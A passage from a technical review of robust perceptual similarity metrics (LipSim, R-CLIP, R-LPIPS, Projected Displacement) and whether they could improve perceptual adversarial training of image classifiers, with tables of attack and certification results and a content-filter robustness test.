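For example, let f(x) = (1, 0), a = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (0.6, 0.8). The distances are 0.2 and 0.4, so M = 0.2. The length of a − b is √(0.04 + 0.04), or 0.283, which gives R = 0.71. A cruder bound, which assumes each distance can change by the full ‖δ‖ in the attacker's favor, gives a certified radius of only 0.1. LipSim's bound is larger because a single change to the reference affects both distances, and the attacker can't choose the two effects separately.

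The certificate requires the network's output to have a length of at least 1 before scaling. LipSim abstains when the output is shorter, but that never happened on NIGHTS.

| Training margin | No attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

*Agreement with human choices on NIGHTS in LipSim. The certified columns count only correct rankings that no L2 change of the given size can reverse.*

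These radii are very small. An L2 change of 108/255, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph, alters each colour value by about a quarter of one brightness step. PAT's ImageNet-100 tests use an L2 limit 11 times as large.

Beyond the certified radius, LipSim still resists L2 attacks well. At a limit of 2.0, it agrees with people 72.2% of the time, compared with 0.9% for DreamSim. Its resistance to L∞ attacks depends heavily on the attack used, and it scores well under ordinary PGD mostly because that attack is weak. *LipSim* reports 75.3% agreement under PGD with a limit of 0.03, but only 15.2% under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack.

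PAT limits one distance instead of comparing two, and the Lipschitz property is useful there as well. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine distance equals half the squared L2 distance, so

$$d(x,x+\delta)=\tfrac12\|f(x)-f(x+\delta)\|_2^2\le\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2$$

An L2 change of up to 0.5 can never produce a LipSim distance above 0.125. If PAT used LipSim with a limit of 0.125, the ball would therefore contain every such change, including faint noise chosen by an attacker.

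LipSim's certificate doesn't rule out small distances between images that are obviously different. A network that gave every image the same embedding would also be 1-Lipschitz, even though the distance between any two images would be zero. Only training on human judgements discourages LipSim from making this kind of mistake.

### R-CLIP

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. Croce and colleagues made the image network more robust with an existing method called FARE, which minimizes

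$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

FARE keeps the original encoder φ_orig fixed and trains a new encoder φ to give an attacked image the same embedding that φ_orig gives the clean one. The training needs no class labels or human judgements, only photographs. The researchers trained on ImageNet for two epochs with an L∞ limit of 4/255 on the attacks. They call the result R-CLIP and also tested a version fine-tuned on NIGHTS.

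| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, L∞ | NIGHTS, L2 | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, L∞ | BAPPS, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| R-CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 19.0% | 6.0% |
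| R-CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% | 20.1% |

*Agreement with human choices in Croce and colleagues. APGD alters the reference image, with an L∞ limit of 4/255 or an L2 limit of 3. The LipSim row is the version trained with a margin of 0.5.*

On NIGHTS, the tuned R-CLIP nearly matches DreamSim on unattacked images and is far more robust to attack than any earlier metric. Adding attack steps or using the gradient-free Square Attack hardly changed the results for untuned R-CLIP, so misleading gradients are unlikely to explain its robustness.

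R-CLIP is much weaker on BAPPS, whose distortions are closer to the changes PAT tries to cover. All its scores under attack are below the 50% expected from guessing, and without tuning it scores lower than R-LPIPS and LipSim under L2 attack. The attacked BAPPS scores for R-LPIPS and LipSim are identical in both columns, which may be a copying error in the paper. Even if they are correct, R-LPIPS does far worse here than in its own paper, where the attacks used ordinary PGD and altered the distorted patches instead of the reference.

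Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but R-CLIP agrees with people more often than CLIP does, even without an attack. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that carry no meaning for people. This seems to conflict with the early PAT preprint, in which adversarially trained ResNet-50s matched human judgements of visibility less well than an ordinary one. However, the two studies compared different networks and layers, and they used different human tasks. People in the PAT study had to notice a change, while the judgements used to test R-CLIP came from people choosing the more similar of two pictures. R-CLIP's gain on two-alternative tests may therefore not make it better at predicting when a change becomes visible, which is what PAT needs.

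### A content-filtering test

Croce and colleagues also tested the metrics as filters for sexually explicit images. The filter compares each new image with 1,500 stored images, 500 each from safe, unsafe and intermediate categories, and assigns it the category of the most similar stored image. An attacker alters an unsafe image to bring its embedding closer to those of 16 safe images, keeping the change within an L∞ limit of 8/255. The attacker knows the metric but not the stored images.

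| Metric | Unsafe images caught, no attack | Caught under attack | Passed as safe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.0% |
| DreamSim | 95.6% | 5.4% | 84.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 62.6% | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| LipSim | 65.8% | 26.2% | 50.2% |
| R-CLIP | 92.2% | 75.0% | 18.6% |

*Results from Croce and colleagues, with R-CLIP not tuned on NIGHTS. The remaining images went to the intermediate category.*

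R-CLIP is the only metric that works well both with and without an attack, even though the attack limit is twice the one used in its training. It is less reliable against attacks that try to make safe images look unsafe, which cut its accuracy on safe images from 88.6% to 50.6%.

The researchers then combined R-CLIP with the detector that the makers of the LAION-5B image collection used to remove unsafe images, rejecting an image if either detector flagged it. For this test they dropped the intermediate category. Under attack, the combination caught 91.0% of unsafe images, compared with 28.2% for the LAION detector alone. However, the share of unaltered safe images accepted fell from 98.2% to 89.6%.

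The filtering test shows that a robust metric can be useful on its own, but not that it would be a good training bound. The filter only has to find the right category, while PAT needs a distance that tracks how visible a change is.

### Whether they improve PAT

The R-LPIPS paper uses adversarial training to adjust the metric's weights. Its experiments on classifiers only attack PAT networks that Laidlaw and colleagues had already trained. Ghazanfari and colleagues leave training a classifier with R-LPIPS, which they call R-PAT, to future work, and no later paper seems to have done it. In *Position*, Dai and colleagues describe R-LPIPS as a new metric that Ghazanfari and colleagues "then use with adversarial training" to resist unforeseen attacks, but the R-LPIPS paper doesn't support this.

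*LipSim* and Croce and colleagues don't report training a PAT classifier either. The closest experiment in *LipSim* uses each metric to label photographs from ten ImageNet classes by finding the ten most similar training images. Without an attack, LipSim was right 85.3% of the time and DreamSim 99.0%. This measures how well the embeddings separate classes, not whether a classifier trained within a LipSim bound would be robust.

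For an R-PAT experiment, researchers would have to choose a new limit for each metric, based on how often people notice the changes, then compare the classifiers on the same held-out attacks. They would also have to keep the metric's network separate from the classifier, because self-bounded PAT uses the classifier's own activations. With R-CLIP this could take a lot of compute, because Fast-LPA makes about 30 passes through the external network for each training image it attacks. That is manageable with AlexNet but much less so with a large modern encoder.

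### The circularity problem

Laidlaw and colleagues introduced the LPIPS bound to replace Lp bounds, but the robust metrics still rely on Lp bounds. R-LPIPS and R-CLIP are trained with L∞ attacks, and LipSim's certificate covers L2 changes. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes the relation between Lp norms and human perception as "not straightforward".

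The problem is clearest for small warps. Shifting a small picture with one sharp edge by a single pixel can produce an L2 distance of 9.8. LipSim's bound then allows a LipSim distance of up to 48, but a cosine distance can never exceed 2, so the bound doesn't restrict the distance this shift can produce. An attacker who finds an invisible warp with a large LipSim distance has the same advantage as before. The main tests of all three metrics use Lp-bounded attacks, so they don't show how the metrics respond to adversarial warping or recolouring. Croce and colleagues include L2 attacks as a stand-in for unseen threats, but these also limit pixel changes.

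One could add warps and colour changes to the metric's training, but someone would first have to decide which of them are invisible, and the metric was meant to determine that.

Defenders of these metrics can reply that training on a small Lp ball is sound, though incomplete. If every change in the ball is invisible, a good metric should give all of them small distances, and LPIPS often doesn't. Lp training corrects these failures, which are also the easiest to exploit because standard PGD finds them in a few dozen steps. The metric can still use what it learned from human judgments about other kinds of change. R-CLIP was trained only on L∞ attacks but kept 66.1% agreement on NIGHTS under L2 attack, which shows some transfer beyond the training bound.

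This reply is convincing for faint noise. It doesn't help with visible changes that get small distances, and Lp training could even worsen that problem by making a metric less sensitive to changes. Researchers could test whether R-LPIPS underrates obvious changes by using the *E-LPIPS* attack that moves one photograph towards another.

### Bounds based on class information

A training bound doesn't have to measure visibility. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, ask instead whether a change moves an image towards another class. Their measure, Projected Displacement (PD), compares the change with the directions from the image x to stored training images of other classes:

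$$d_{PD}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\ \frac{\max(\delta^\top u,\,0)}{\tfrac12\|\tilde x-x\|_2},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\|\tilde x-x\|_2}$$

Each x̃ is a stored image from another class, and u is the direction towards it. Suppose x shows a cat and a stored picture of a dog is at an L2 distance of 40. A change that moves 10 units towards the dog scores 10/20 = 0.5 for that direction. Moving halfway scores 1, the usual threshold, and replacing the cat with the dog scores 2. A change at right angles to every stored direction scores zero, however large it is. Random noise tends to score low because, in so many dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to any particular direction.

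Muthukumar and colleagues tested PD on ImageNet with 50 stored images per class. They applied 30 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and used the differences between images of different classes as changes that alter the label. PD gave low scores to most corruptions and high scores to the class changes. It separated the two groups about as well as DreamSim did, without any human judgements. No L∞ limit could separate them.

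PD has two practical advantages for adversarial training. Its allowed set is convex, so an attack can project back into it exactly instead of searching for a nearby permitted image as PPGD does. PD also addresses the risk that PAT trains on an image whose true class has changed. It requires the correct class of x, which the training labels already provide.

The protection is incomplete because PD relies only on the stored images, so a change that adds a dog unlike any of them could still score low. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier is never wrong within the threshold of an ideal version of PD, but computing that version requires the true label of every possible image. PD also allows heavy, obvious blur and noise, so training on all the changes it allows would require much more than resistance to invisible changes and might reduce clean accuracy.

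Nobody seems to have trained a classifier with PD yet. Muthukumar and colleagues tested only existing robust classifiers. They ran AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 16/255, then projected the results into a PD set. The best classifier's accuracy rose from 25% under L∞ alone to 32% with the added PD limit. As the paper defines the test, the PD limit was also 16/255, or about 0.06, far below the threshold of 1. AutoAttack did not account for PD during its search, so an attack that did would probably lower these accuracies.

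*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) builds a distance from the activations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, much as LPIPS does with an ordinary network, but uses it to explain classifiers' decisions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training against models of natural variation, such as changes in lighting and weather. This approach can cover large, visible changes that PAT leaves out, but it requires choosing the kinds of variation in advance, which PAT was designed to avoid.

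In *Position*, Dai and colleagues suggest using generative models to learn a broader set of realistic changes. They also point out that no theory explains when training on an approximate set of attacks should protect against the true set. Without such a theory, researchers can't predict how well a metric would work in PAT from its agreement with people or its resistance to attack. They would have to train classifiers with it to find out.
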